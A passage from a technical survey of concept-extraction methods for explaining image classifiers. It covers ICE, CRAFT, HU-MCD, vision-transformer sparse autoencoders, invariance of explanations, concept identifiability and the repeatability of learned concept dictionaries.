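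The weight of concept $i$ for the class is $w_c \cdot v_i$, which is the same for every image. If "ears" has a weight of 6 for "rabbit" and an average strength of 0.5, it contributes 3 to the logit. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network is not linear, so the weights can change from image to image, and ICE can only estimate an average. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last feature map. The same restriction applies to much of the field, and Kumar and Ahuja note that their faithfulness test follows earlier methods in using only the final linear layer.

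To show a concept in an image, ICE rescales the concept's map of strengths to run from 0 to 1 and highlights the positions above 0.5. If an analyst rescales each image separately, the strongest position is always highlighted, even when the concept is barely present. ICE's human study avoided this problem by using only images in which the concept was strong.

The researchers recruited 157 participants online and divided them into nine groups. Each group saw concepts from one network and one extraction method. For each test image, participants saw one highlighted concept and chose which of five sets of example images from the same class it belonged to. They answered 15 such questions after five practice images. Random guessing would score 20% on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored lower.

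| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did significantly better than PCA in all three cases, but significantly better than k-means only on Inception-V3. With only about 17 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The k-means condition stood in for ACE but clustered positions in the feature map, so the results don't show how people would have done with ACE's segments. On the first network, people who saw PCA concepts were right half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, yet both groups rated their confidence at about 78%.

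### Receptive fields

ICE's heatmap shows where a concept is strong, but the vector at a position depends on more of the image than the cell drawn for it. The region that can influence the vector is its receptive field, which grows with each layer. Let $r$ be the width of the field and $j$ the distance between neighbouring positions, both measured in pixels of the original image. A layer with a filter $k$ positions wide increases the width to

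$$r' = r + (k-1)\,j.$$

A pooling layer that halves the grid also doubles $j$ for the layers after it.

*DenseCap* (2015) describes VGG-16 as having 13 convolutions with 3 × 3 filters and five 2 × 2 pooling layers. After the fourth pooling layer, the receptive field is 100 pixels wide and neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. Each of the last three convolutions adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, so the width grows to 132, 164 and 196. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives 164 × 164 pixels for the network's "convolution layer 5", which is correct for the second-to-last convolution, but the last one has a receptive field of 196 × 196.

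For a 224 × 224 pixel input, the last convolution produces a 14 × 14 grid, and a heatmap draws each cell as a 16 × 16 pixel square. A cell in the middle covers about 0.5% of the image but can depend on about three quarters of it. A bright cell over a rabbit's ears therefore does not prove that the evidence is there, because the network may be responding partly to grass some distance away.

The receptive field is only an upper limit on the area that affects a cell, since the network may make little use of its outer parts. Zhang and colleagues also point to earlier work that successfully used feature maps to segment images, which suggests that cells often correspond to the part of the image beneath them. But a map of concept strengths cannot show whether this is true in a particular case. To find out, an analyst must change the pixels and see how the concept strength responds, or trace the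 strength back to the pixels. ACE avoids this problem because it removes the rest of the photograph.

### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and pixel maps

CRAFT returns to pieces of the image, but uses rectangular crops instead of segments. Modern networks often train on crops, so an enlarged crop is closer to a normal input than a stretched segment surrounded by grey. CRAFT runs each crop through the encoder and averages the feature map over all positions. Each crop becomes one row of the matrix that NMF factorizes into concepts, so a row mixes a part such as the ears with any background in the same rectangle. CRAFT avoids the grey filling but still assumes that the network recognizes a part after enlargement.

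Fel and colleagues argue that giving each position its own row, as ICE does, makes concepts too local, so that grass at the top of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the bottom. The factorization alone cannot cause this, because the rows contain no record of position and identical vectors receive identical strengths. It happens only if the network encodes the two patches differently, for example because of what surrounds them.

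CRAFT can also split a concept into finer ones. Near the output, a network's activations for images of the same class become more alike, so different concepts can merge. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and factorizes their activations from an earlier layer into sub-concepts.

Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers. In the first task, participants tried to pick out the one crop of five that came from a different concept of the same class. Experts were right 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. The other volunteers were right 61% and 67% of the time, a difference that was just statistically significant. In the second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts,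 and chose which group suited it better. They chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a smaller group of more similar images will usually look like a better match.

CRAFT also shows which pixels affect a concept's strength. As in ICE, the strengths $u$ for a new activation $a$ are the non-negative numbers that minimize $\lVert a - Vu \rVert^2$. An iterative procedure finds them, so there is no direct formula to differentiate. Fel and colleagues instead differentiate the conditions that the solution must satisfy. With a fixed dictionary, and leaving aside borderline cases, a tiny change in the activation leaves strengths of zero at zero, while the others behave as in ordinary least squares. If $V_+$ contains only the directions with positive strengths $u_+$, then

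$$\frac{\partial u_+}{\partial a} = (V_+^\top V_+)^{-1} V_+^\top.$$

Backpropagation through the encoder extends this from the activation to the pixels, giving a separate heatmap for each concept, such as "ears" or "fur". An analyst can also avoid gradients by covering parts of the image and solving for the concept strengths again. Unlike ICE's maps, both approaches can pick up evidence anywhere in the receptive field, but they also have the weaknesses of the heatmap technique they use, such as noisy gradients.

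A larger study tested whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five new images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven other new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The groups that saw concept explanations had 22 to 32 people each.

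| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT with pixel maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best of six heatmap techniques | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped most on the first task, which used a biased classifier. By the last session, its users predicted 95.5% of the answers correctly, against 62.9% for people without explanations. The pixel maps seem to have contributed, since people who saw only the concepts scored lower. On the leaf task, CRAFT users scored barely higher than those who saw the best heatmap. On the fox task, which used difficult cases where the model fails, people who saw concept explanations did worse than those who saw none.

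### HU-MCD: masks inside the network

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), try to keep ACE's recognizable pieces without stretching them or padding them with grey. Their method, HU-MCD, gets its segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on human-annotated masks to outline objects and their parts. HU-MCD uses SAM's finest segmentation and keeps every segment that covers at least 1% of the image. It then clusters the segments into subspaces as MCD does. The average number of segments per image sets the number of clusters.

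The main change is that the network processes each segment using a method Balasubramanian and Feizi had proposed, which sends a mask through a convolutional network alongside the image. After each layer, the method keeps values that depend on the visible region and discards those that come only from the hidden region. The segment stays at its original size and position, and the network does not process a fill colour as part of the image.

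Masking is difficult at the edges of a segment, because a filter there covers both visible and hidden pixels. The original scheme extends the visible region outwards with averages of neighbouring pixels. SAM's outlines follow objects so closely that this would erase their shape, turning a car tyre, for example, into a uniform patch. HU-MCD therefore applies the mask only after the first layer has processed the intact image. In a ResNet50, whose first filters are 7 × 7 pixels, this reveals a narrow band around the segment. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, the method shrinks it slightly so that a large background does not reveal the outline of the object in front of it. The researchers call this approach pragmatic and admit that it has flaws.

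In a study comparing HU-MCD with ACE and MCD, 41 people each answered 15 questions covering all three methods and five classes. As in the ICE study, participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class, although they could choose up to three or none. The researchers again excluded participants who scored below 20%.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
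| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognizable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognizable, with a unique description | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

Participants recognized half of MCD's concepts but rarely matched them correctly, because the concepts within a class looked alike. ACE's concepts scored 42.9%, compared with 99% in the earlier odd-one-out test, so these scores depend heavily on the task.

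Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts to SAM. This explains why people recognize them, but then much of the advantage comes from SAM rather than from the network HU-MCD is meant to explain. SAM draws the boundaries before the classifier processes the image, so a pattern that matters to the classifier but crosses those boundaries may never become a concept.

Tests on the classifier itself are more relevant to this concern. For 500 images from ten classes, the researchers removed concepts in order of importance and measured accuracy against the share of pixels removed. Unlike ACE's original test, this accounts for the area each concept covers. Accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD. When the researchers instead added concepts to a blank image, HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD, while ACE was close to random.

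*ConceptScope* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to find biases in image collections, criticizes HU-MCD's concepts as too coarse. It contrasts HU-MCD concepts such as "airplane tail" and "sky" with "military aircraft" and "landing", which its own autoencoders find. SAM's segments also cannot easily represent colours and textures that do not fill a region of their own.

### What each method requires

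The table lists what each method needs from the network. It includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a transformer's patches, which are the main alternative when the network has no convolutional feature map.

| Method | One row represents | Spatial grid | Non-negative activations | Pooling followed by a linear layer | Changes to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | An enlarged segment on grey | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | None |
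| ICE | One position in the feature map | Needed | Needed | Needed for constant weights | None |
| CRAFT | A pooled, enlarged crop | Not needed | Needed | Not strictly, but the head must accept pooled activations | None |
| HU-MCD | A masked segment in its original place | Needed for masking | Not needed | Needed for importance scores | Masking in the convolutional layers, without retraining |
| SAE on patches | One patch token | Needed for maps | Not needed | Not needed for extraction | None |

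ACE mainly requires that the network tolerate cutting, stretching and grey filling, and CRAFT has a weaker version of the same requirement. ACE appears to require the least only because this requirement is not architectural. An analyst can check for a ReLU or a pooling layer by reading the network's code, but must run an experiment to check whether the network tolerates altered images.

### Vision transformers

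Vision transformers do not meet several of these requirements. Their activations can be negative, and their receptive fields do not grow gradually from layer to layer. In each layer, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, so a token can depend on the entire image after a single layer. A position in VGG-16 cannot depend on the entire image even after 13 convolutions.

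Many transformers compute the class scores from a separate class token, which does not correspond to any patch, instead of averaging over positions. ICE's formula for the logit relies on that average, so it does not apply to these models.

A vision transformer's patch tokens form a grid that matches the layout of the image. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses a version of DINOv2 that divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. This gives 256 patch tokens, plus one class token and four extra tokens called registers. The paper discards the class token and registers and trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the patch tokens. Each row of the SAE's input is the vector of one patch, so putting a concept's strengths back in the grid gives a map of where it is active in the image.

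An ordinary SAE treats every row separately, so it has no information about which patches are neighbours. The paper argues that this fragments visual concepts. Its alternative links each patch to all others within two grid steps (up to 12 neighbours) and uses these links during training. This assumes that neighbouring patches tend to share concepts, which is reasonable for fur or grass but less so for a thin whisker.

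*DisParQ* (2026), which explains the same kind of model, assigns each patch exactly one concept, whereas an SAE can give a patch several overlapping ones. It also gives each patch an attribute that describes how the concept looks in that image. This clearly divides the image into parts. Like k-means, DisParQ cannot represent a patch that contains both ear and grass as a mixture, but the attribute preserves some of the variation that k-means would lose.

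Other work uses patch concepts for practical tasks. *ConceptScope* turns an SAE's maps into masks to remove or isolate a concept within an image. *TORINO* (2026) reduces the number of tokens in models that process both images and text by grouping patches that share active SAE concepts and keeping one representative token per group.

None of this establishes that a patch's concept comes from the pixels beneath it. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a direct attempt to transfer its concept extraction method, which ties concepts to language and then fits directions to them, from convolutional networks to a transformer. On the transformer, the directions reconstructed the patch tokens well, but the concepts no longer picked out parts of objects as they had in convolutional networks. Deleting concepts had almost no effect, with a score of 0.02.

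The paper treats this as a negative result and suggests working with the class token and its attention to the patches instead. However, the deletion score is hard to interpret. If the deletion happens after the tokens last exchange information, it cannot affect a prediction that depends only on the class token. A score near zero may therefore mean either that the concepts are irrelevant or that the test changed tokens that could no longer influence the output.

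*ConEx* (2026) has a similar limit. It scores the importance of concepts for transformers across whole images, but leaves locating them as an open problem. A solution would have to trace each concept through the attention layers and then from patches to pixels. It would also need a test of whether the location is right for that concept, because existing checks of spatial accuracy work on pixels, not concepts.

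## Invariance and repeatability of concepts

A concept explanation can change for reasons unrelated to the model's decision. If shifting a photograph a few pixels leaves the class scores unchanged, the concepts in the explanation should stay the same. They should also stay the same if someone rotates the coordinates of activation space and adjusts the head to compensate, because the network still computes the same function. Rerunning the extraction with a new random seed changes neither the image nor the network, so it should return the same dictionary. Existing methods often fail to meet these requirements, and the cause differs for each one.

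### Transformations of the image

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) start from a model whose predictions stay the same under a set of transformations, such as all horizontal and vertical shifts. The set must form a group, which means that it contains the transformation that does nothing, a transformation that undoes each member, and the combination of any two members applied in a row. Shifts form a group if pixels that leave the image on one side re-enter on the other.

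A model $f$ is invariant if $f(\tau x) = f(x)$ for every image $x$ and every transformation $\tau$, where $\tau x$ is the transformed image. A heatmap for such a model should be equivariant rather than invariant, meaning that it changes with the image. If a rabbit in the image moves ten pixels to the right, the bright patch over its head should move with it. A list of the concepts in the image contains no locations, so it should be invariant.

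To measure this, let $e(x)$ be a list of zeros and ones that records which concepts are present. The invariance score compares the list for the original image with the lists for all transformed versions:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{G}} s\big(e(\tau x),\, e(x)\big).$$

Here $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of transformations in the group, and $s$ is the share of concepts on which the two lists agree. If the explanation consists of real numbers, $s$ is instead the cosine similarity, which ignores their overall scale. A score of 1 means that no transformation changes the explanation.

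TCAV and similar methods detect a concept by applying a classifier $c$ to the activation, so $e(x) = c(h(x))$. If the encoder is invariant, then

$$e(\tau x) = c(h(\tau x)) = c(h(x)) = e(x),$$

and the explanation is invariant too. The proof uses no property of the classifier, so it covers every concept and every way of training. Without an invariant encoder there is no such general guarantee. Some classifiers may still be invariant, but whenever $h(\tau x)$ and $h(x)$ differ, there is a classifier that gives them different answers. An invariant model is not enough either, because its early layers can change with the image even though its output does not.

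Suppose a layer has one channel and four positions, and a photograph with ears on the left produces the map (5, 0, 0, 0). Shifting the photograph by one position gives (0, 5, 0, 0). If the head averages the positions, the logit stays the same. But the output of a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) that uses only the first position falls from 5 to 0. With a detection threshold of 1, this probe detects ears in the original but in none of the three shifted versions, so its invariance score is 0.25. A probe that uses the average of the positions outputs 1.25 for all four versions, so it detects ears in each of them and scores 1.

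A probe could easily end up like this. If the ears are at the top left in most of the example photographs, a linear classifier trained on the whole map will put most of its weight there.

Pooling gives invariance but discards location. One cannot tell from the value 1.25 where the ears were, or whether the map was (5, 0, 0, 0) or had 1.25 at every position. ICE keeps this information by applying the same dictionary at each position. Shifting the feature map then only reorders the concept strengths, so the concept's map is equivariant and its average is invariant.

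In most real networks this holds only approximately. Neighbouring positions in VGG-16's last convolutional layer correspond to points 16 pixels apart in the input image, so shifting the photograph by five pixels does not move the feature map by a whole number of positions, and its values change. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoided this problem in their main image experiment by building a network whose filters move one pixel at a time and whose edges wrap around.

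### Experiments on invariant and equivariant layers

That experiment used FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The researchers added a ten-pixel black border to each picture so that none of the 100 shifts they tested would cut off part of the garment. They trained probes for the concepts "top" and "shoe" on 200 examples, using classifiers with linear and curved boundaries. One set of probes used the output of the last convolution, which is equivariant, and the other used the first layer after global average pooling, which is invariant. The researchers computed the invariance score on 500 test pictures. They ran similar tests on heartbeat recordings shifted in time and on 3D point clouds with the points reordered.

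The results agreed with the theorem. Concept probes were reliably invariant only on invariant layers, while probes on equivariant layers scored below 1. This was true for both types of classifier, so a more flexible boundary did not make probes on equivariant layers reliably invariant.

A related method that explains a prediction by finding training images with similar activations needs an invariant encoder for the same reason. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested it on a network for colour photographs, using rotations and reflections. The explanations' average invariance was 0.98 with activations from a late layer and 0.64 with those from an early one. The layer mattered less for another method, which rebuilds an activation as a weighted average of training examples and scored 0.87 on the late layer and 0.83 on the early one. The network was only approximately invariant, so the theorem does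 not imply a score of 1 for either method.

Most classifiers in use are also only approximately invariant, and their explanations can be much less stable than their predictions. The researchers trained a network without global pooling on randomly shifted pictures, which made its predictions almost invariant, but its heatmaps still did not move properly with the image. In the network for colour photographs, predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance. These gradients are taken with respect to the pixels, so the result is directly relevant to CRAFT's gradient-based pixel maps. It is only indirect evidence about TCAV, which uses gradients with respect to activations.

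Heatmaps can fail even on an exactly invariant model if their baseline, the input that stands for absent pixels, is unsuitable. Gradient Shap, a heatmap technique, uses random baselines, which change when shifted, unlike a black image. It gave very different maps for shifted pictures of clothing to which the model assigned the same probability. In five examples that the researchers picked to illustrate the failure, the cosine similarity between the expected and actual maps ranged from 0.06 to 0.21.

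### Averaging over the group

There is a general repair for an explanation that should be invariant but isn't. The analyst computes it for every transformed version of the image and takes the average:

$$e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{G}} e(\tau x).$$

Shifting the image first only reorders the terms in the sum, so the average is exactly invariant. For the probe on the first position, the four shifts give 5, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.25. In this example, averaging over the group gives the same number as pooling and also loses the location.

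Averaging over the whole group takes one run of the encoder and the explanation for each transformation, or 100 runs per picture for the clothing network. Some groups are far too large for this. A cloud of 1,000 points has well over $10^{32}$ reorderings, so an analyst can only average over a random sample, which gives approximate invariance. In tests on heartbeats and clothing, the score rose steadily with sample size and reached 1 when the sample covered the whole group. It rose faster for the probes with curved boundaries. The researchers suggest increasing the sample only until the explanation is invariant enough for its purpose.

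The average also means something different from the original explanation. If $e$ records whether a probe detects "ears", then $e_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is the share of shifted versions in which it does. A value of 0.25 means that the probe detects ears in a quarter of the shifted versions, not that ears are a quarter present in the original. For this reason, Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer methods that are invariant without averaging. They also advise against averaging when the model itself is not invariant, since this would hide real differences in its behaviour.

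### Why invariance does not establish faithfulness

If shifting the input to each layer of a network only shifts that layer's output, the network performs the same computation on a shifted image, but at different positions. An explanation that lists "ears" for one version of the image and "grass" for the other implies a difference in computation that does not exist. A list of concepts for such a network must therefore be invariant to shifts to be faithful.

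The argument is weaker for a network that has learned to give the same answer. It might use one set of channels to recognize rabbits that face left and another to recognize rabbits that face right. Mirroring a photograph would then leave the class score unchanged, but a faithful explanation could list different concepts.

A method can also easily be invariant without being faithful to the model. One that returns "grass" for every image gets a perfect score, although its output contains no information about the model. A less obvious example is a probe trained on pooled activations with randomly shuffled labels. Its direction is meaningless, but the theorem still guarantees that it is invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore present the score as one measure among several, not as a complete evaluation.

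### Coordinates in activation space

The numbers in an activation depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate every activation and make the head undo the rotation first, the model's output for every image and the distances between activations stay the same.

K-means depends only on distances, so it finds the same groups after a rotation. The directions that PCA finds rotate with the data, and the concept strengths stay the same except for a possible change of sign. NMF depends on the axes. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the activation (0, 4) into roughly (−2.83, 2.83), which NMF cannot represent because one number is negative. This dependence is not necessarily a flaw in a layer that ends with a ReLU. The ReLU acts on one channel at a time, which gives the original axes a role in the computation that rotated axes would not have.

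*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a concept classifier that is provably unaffected by such changes. The paper's first aim was to remove TCAV's assumption that a flat boundary separates images with a concept from images without it. Its example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network's final linear layer requires the classes to be linearly separable, but striped animals need not be linearly separable from the others. For instance, the activations could lie near the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

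The method replaces the concept direction with a region, which may consist of several separate clusters. It assumes that activations close together in a crowded part of the space agree on whether the concept is present. A kernel $\kappa(a, b)$ measures closeness, and the concept density compares an activation with $N$ examples that have the concept ($a_i^+$) and $N$ that do not ($a_i^-$):

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^-).$$

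The concept activation region is roughly where the density is positive. With the kernel $\kappa(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2}$ and one example of each animal, the density for "stripes" is about 0.37 at the tiger and the zebra and about −0.37 at the lion and the cow, so all four are on the correct side. A support vector classifier avoids comparing each activation with every example, because it needs only some of them. Its boundary is the curved one from the invariance experiments.

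A kernel is radial if it depends only on the distance between two activations. Rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole activation space preserve all distances, so they change neither a radial kernel's values nor the predictions of the classifier that uses it. If the training of TCAV's linear classifier does not favour particular axes, a rotation also leaves TCAV's directional derivative unchanged, because the boundary and the gradient rotate together.

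The guarantee does not cover rescaling single channels, which can change a concept region even if the head's weights are adjusted to keep the model's output the same. For example, dividing the first channel by ten and multiplying the head's weights for it by ten moves the tiger to (0.1, 1), very close to the cow at (−0.1, 1). The tiger's density for "stripes" then falls from 0.37 to about 0.009, although the model still computes the same function.

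The researchers compared regions with linear probes on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples of each concept. The regions classified new examples considerably more accurately than the probes, especially in the later layers. However, a flexible classifier can find a concept in a form the network does not use. If separating "stripes" from other examples takes a curved boundary in the penultimate layer, the linear layer that follows cannot turn the concept into a single contribution to a class score.

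The TCAR score, which links concepts with classes, is the fraction of a class's images whose activations lie in the concept's region. The researchers compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class's images that show the concept according to human annotations. Over all pairs of classes and concepts, the correlation on birds was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV, and on digits it was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV. TCAV wrongly associated American crows with yellow wings, for example.

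This comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR estimates how often a concept appears in a class, while TCAV measures whether moving along the concept direction raises the class score. If every rabbit photograph contains grass, "grass" can have a TCAR score of 1 for "rabbit" even if grass has no effect on the head's output. The correlations are good evidence that the regions detect concepts, but not that the model relies on them.

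Because the density is a smooth function of the activation, any heatmap technique can also show which pixels affect it. On the digits, the maps for "loop" and "curvature" correlated at 0.71, which makes sense because loops are curved. The concept maps correlated only weakly with ordinary heatmaps of the same predictions (below 0.25 in all the data sets). Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as a sign that the maps are specific to their concepts.

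### Several dictionaries for the same activations

Automatic extraction can also produce different concepts even when the images, the network and the coordinates are all fixed. Suppose a layer with two channels produces the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) for two images, and an analyst uses NMF to extract two concepts. One possible dictionary consists of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of (2, 1) for the first image and (1, 2) for the second. Another consists of (2, 1) and (1, 2), with strengths of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both reconstruct the activations exactly using only non-negative numbers.

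If the first channel responds to ears and the second to fur, then under the first dictionary both images contain ears and fur in different amounts, while under the second each image contains one concept of its own, a blend of ears and fur. There are many other solutions, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3) with strengths of (5/8, 1/8) and (1/8, 5/8). The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so the analyst cannot use it to choose among them.

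More varied images can make the dictionary unique. If the data also included (4, 0), from an image with only ears, and (0, 4), from an image with only fur, the first dictionary would be the only exact solution, apart from the order and length of its directions. Uniqueness therefore depends on both the method's constraints and the data.

### When concepts are identifiable

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, derive conditions under which extraction must find the right concepts. They assume that a list of true components $z$, such as the wingspan and beak length of a bird, generates each image. The layer encodes these components linearly, so $a = Dz$, where $D$ is an invertible matrix. An extraction method returns a matrix $M$ with one direction per row. It identifies the components if

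$$Ma = PSz$$

for every image, where $P$ changes only the order of the components and $S$ only their scale. Two runs that both succeed can then differ only in order and scale, so identifiability implies repeatability.

Without further assumptions, many matrices fit the activations equally well, as in the example with (2, 1) and (1, 2). Leemann and colleagues transfer known theorems for PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions with statistically independent strengths. They also develop two methods, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA), which use each component's effect on the pixels.

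| Method | Condition on the components | Condition on the encoding | Condition on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular directions of equal length | None |
| ICA | Independent, and at most one follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution | Any invertible matrix | None |
| DMA | None | Any invertible matrix, and the encoder ignores changes that no component causes | Each component affects different pixels |
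| IMA | None | As for DMA | The components' effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative sizes vary between images |

The conditions for PCA and ICA rarely hold for the concepts in a class. In rabbits, for example, long ears and fur usually occur together, so they are not independent. DMA allows such dependence. It searches for directions whose gradients, traced back to the input, highlight separate groups of pixels. The groups may differ from image to image, so the ears can appear in different places. But the colour and the shape of an ear affect the same pixels, which violates DMA's condition.

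IMA covers some of these cases because it allows effects to overlap as long as they are perpendicular. Its extra condition on the effects' sizes excludes ambiguous divisions, such as Leemann and colleagues' example of splitting the sky into "left sky" and "right sky". If both parts always affect the pixels in the same way, the analysis could equally return "upper sky" and "lower sky".

The first tests of the theory used artificial images that satisfied the conditions of one method but not the other. On pictures of four bars that changed brightness or position, DMA recovered the components perfectly and IMA failed. On pictures of a single bar that varied in colour, width and vertical position, IMA succeeded and DMA failed.

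They then trained a classifier on computer-generated scenes with known components and applied the methods to a layer with six channels. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether each extracted concept predicts exactly one component and vice versa. When the components were independent, ICA scored 0.65, DMA 0.37 and PCA 0.34. When the floor and background colours were strongly correlated, DMA scored 0.44 and ICA 0.41. With a somewhat weaker correlation, DMA scored 0.41, PCA 0.38 and ICA 0.31. DMA worked best with dependent concepts, as intended, but none of the methods came close to recovering the true components, partly because real networks don't encode them exactly linearly.

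For large vision models, the theorems are more a warning than a guarantee, because they require as many components as the layer has channels. Sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries don't meet this requirement. Neither does Leemann and colleagues' test on a bird classifier, which extracted 30 concepts from 512 channels, although its first concept did separate mostly white birds from mostly black ones. They acknowledge that real images seldom meet the conditions strictly, and point out that ACE and the later method of Yeh and colleagues have no formal guarantee.

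Identifiability also concerns the components that generated the image, which may differ from what a classifier relies on. If a network recognizes huskies by a mixture of snow and fur, a method that perfectly separates the two describes the photographs correctly but does not return the mixture as a single concept.

### Measuring repeatability

Even without a theoretical guarantee, an analyst can repeat the extraction and compare the dictionaries. The order of the concepts is arbitrary, so the analyst first pairs each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

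In the 2023 comparison of extraction methods, Fel and colleagues ran PCA, k-means and NMF on different 1,000-image subsets of the data and measured how much the paired directions differed between subsets. A lower value means a smaller difference.

| Network | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

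K-means was the most repeatable, followed closely by NMF. PCA was the least repeatable, even though its solution for a given set of activations is normally unique. This is likely because a small change in the data can rotate two directions, or swap their order, when they account for nearly the same amount of variation. The NMF figures need some caution because the study varied the images but not the random starting point, so it did not directly test for the ambiguity in the example with (2, 1) and (1, 2). Two runs with the same starting point can produce similar dictionaries even when other dictionaries fit equally well.

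Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) perform much worse. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues changed only the random seed and compared four training runs on the same data. With all $m$ directions scaled to length 1, they define stability as the average cosine similarity under the best pairing $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(V, V') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \cdot v'_{\pi(i)}.$$

Here a higher value is better, and 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from their order. On DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts, the standard TopK autoencoder reached only 0.542. Altering 5% or 10% of the data set gave similar results. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another. The pair had a cosine similarity of 0.58, which is an angle of about 55 degrees.

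An average similarity of about 0.5 does not show how many concepts returned. Fel and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, it means half of the concepts return and the other half are new. However, the average would also be about 0.5 if every direction had a partner with a similarity of 0.5, in which case no concept would have returned intact. The highest similarity was 0.993, so at least some directions recurred almost exactly. To judge whether a particular explanation is reliable, an analyst needs the similarity for each concept in it.

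### The archetypal remedy

Fel and colleagues propose the archetypal SAE as a remedy. Its concept directions are weighted averages of real activations. In the example with (2, 1) and (1, 2), this constraint would remove the ambiguity. Every weighted average of the two activations lies on the line segment between them, and only the endpoints can reconstruct both activations exactly with non-negative strengths, so the dictionary must be (2, 1) and (1, 2).

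The cluster centres that stand in for the activations stay fixed during training, and the autoencoder learns only the weights. After each step, the procedure sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The relaxed version allows small corrections because cluster centres are averages and do not reach the outer edge of the data.

The comparison on DINOv2 shows how much this helps. The last column gives the stable rank, which is low when a dictionary's directions are concentrated along a few axes.

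| Method | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE (ReLU with a penalty) | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 5.9 |

The relaxed archetypal version is about as repeatable as the two NMF variants, and its reconstructions are nearly as good as the TopK autoencoder's. At least on this measure, analysts can now have a dictionary that is both repeatable and accurate.

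The size of the improvement is harder to judge because, in the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres instead of at a random point. If all the runs use the same centres, they also start from the same dictionary, which would make them more alike regardless of the constraint. Giving an ordinary SAE the same starting dictionary would show how much of the gain comes from the starting dictionary.

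The low stable rank, which the researchers regard as a sign of useful structure, may also make matching easier. When many directions resemble one another, it is easier to find a close partner for each, even if the two represent different concepts. A stable rank of 5.9 limits the average similarity of randomly paired directions within a dictionary to about 0.17, so crowding along one main axis cannot by itself explain a value of 0.927. But the Hungarian algorithm selects the best pairs rather than random ones, so near-duplicates can still raise the value.

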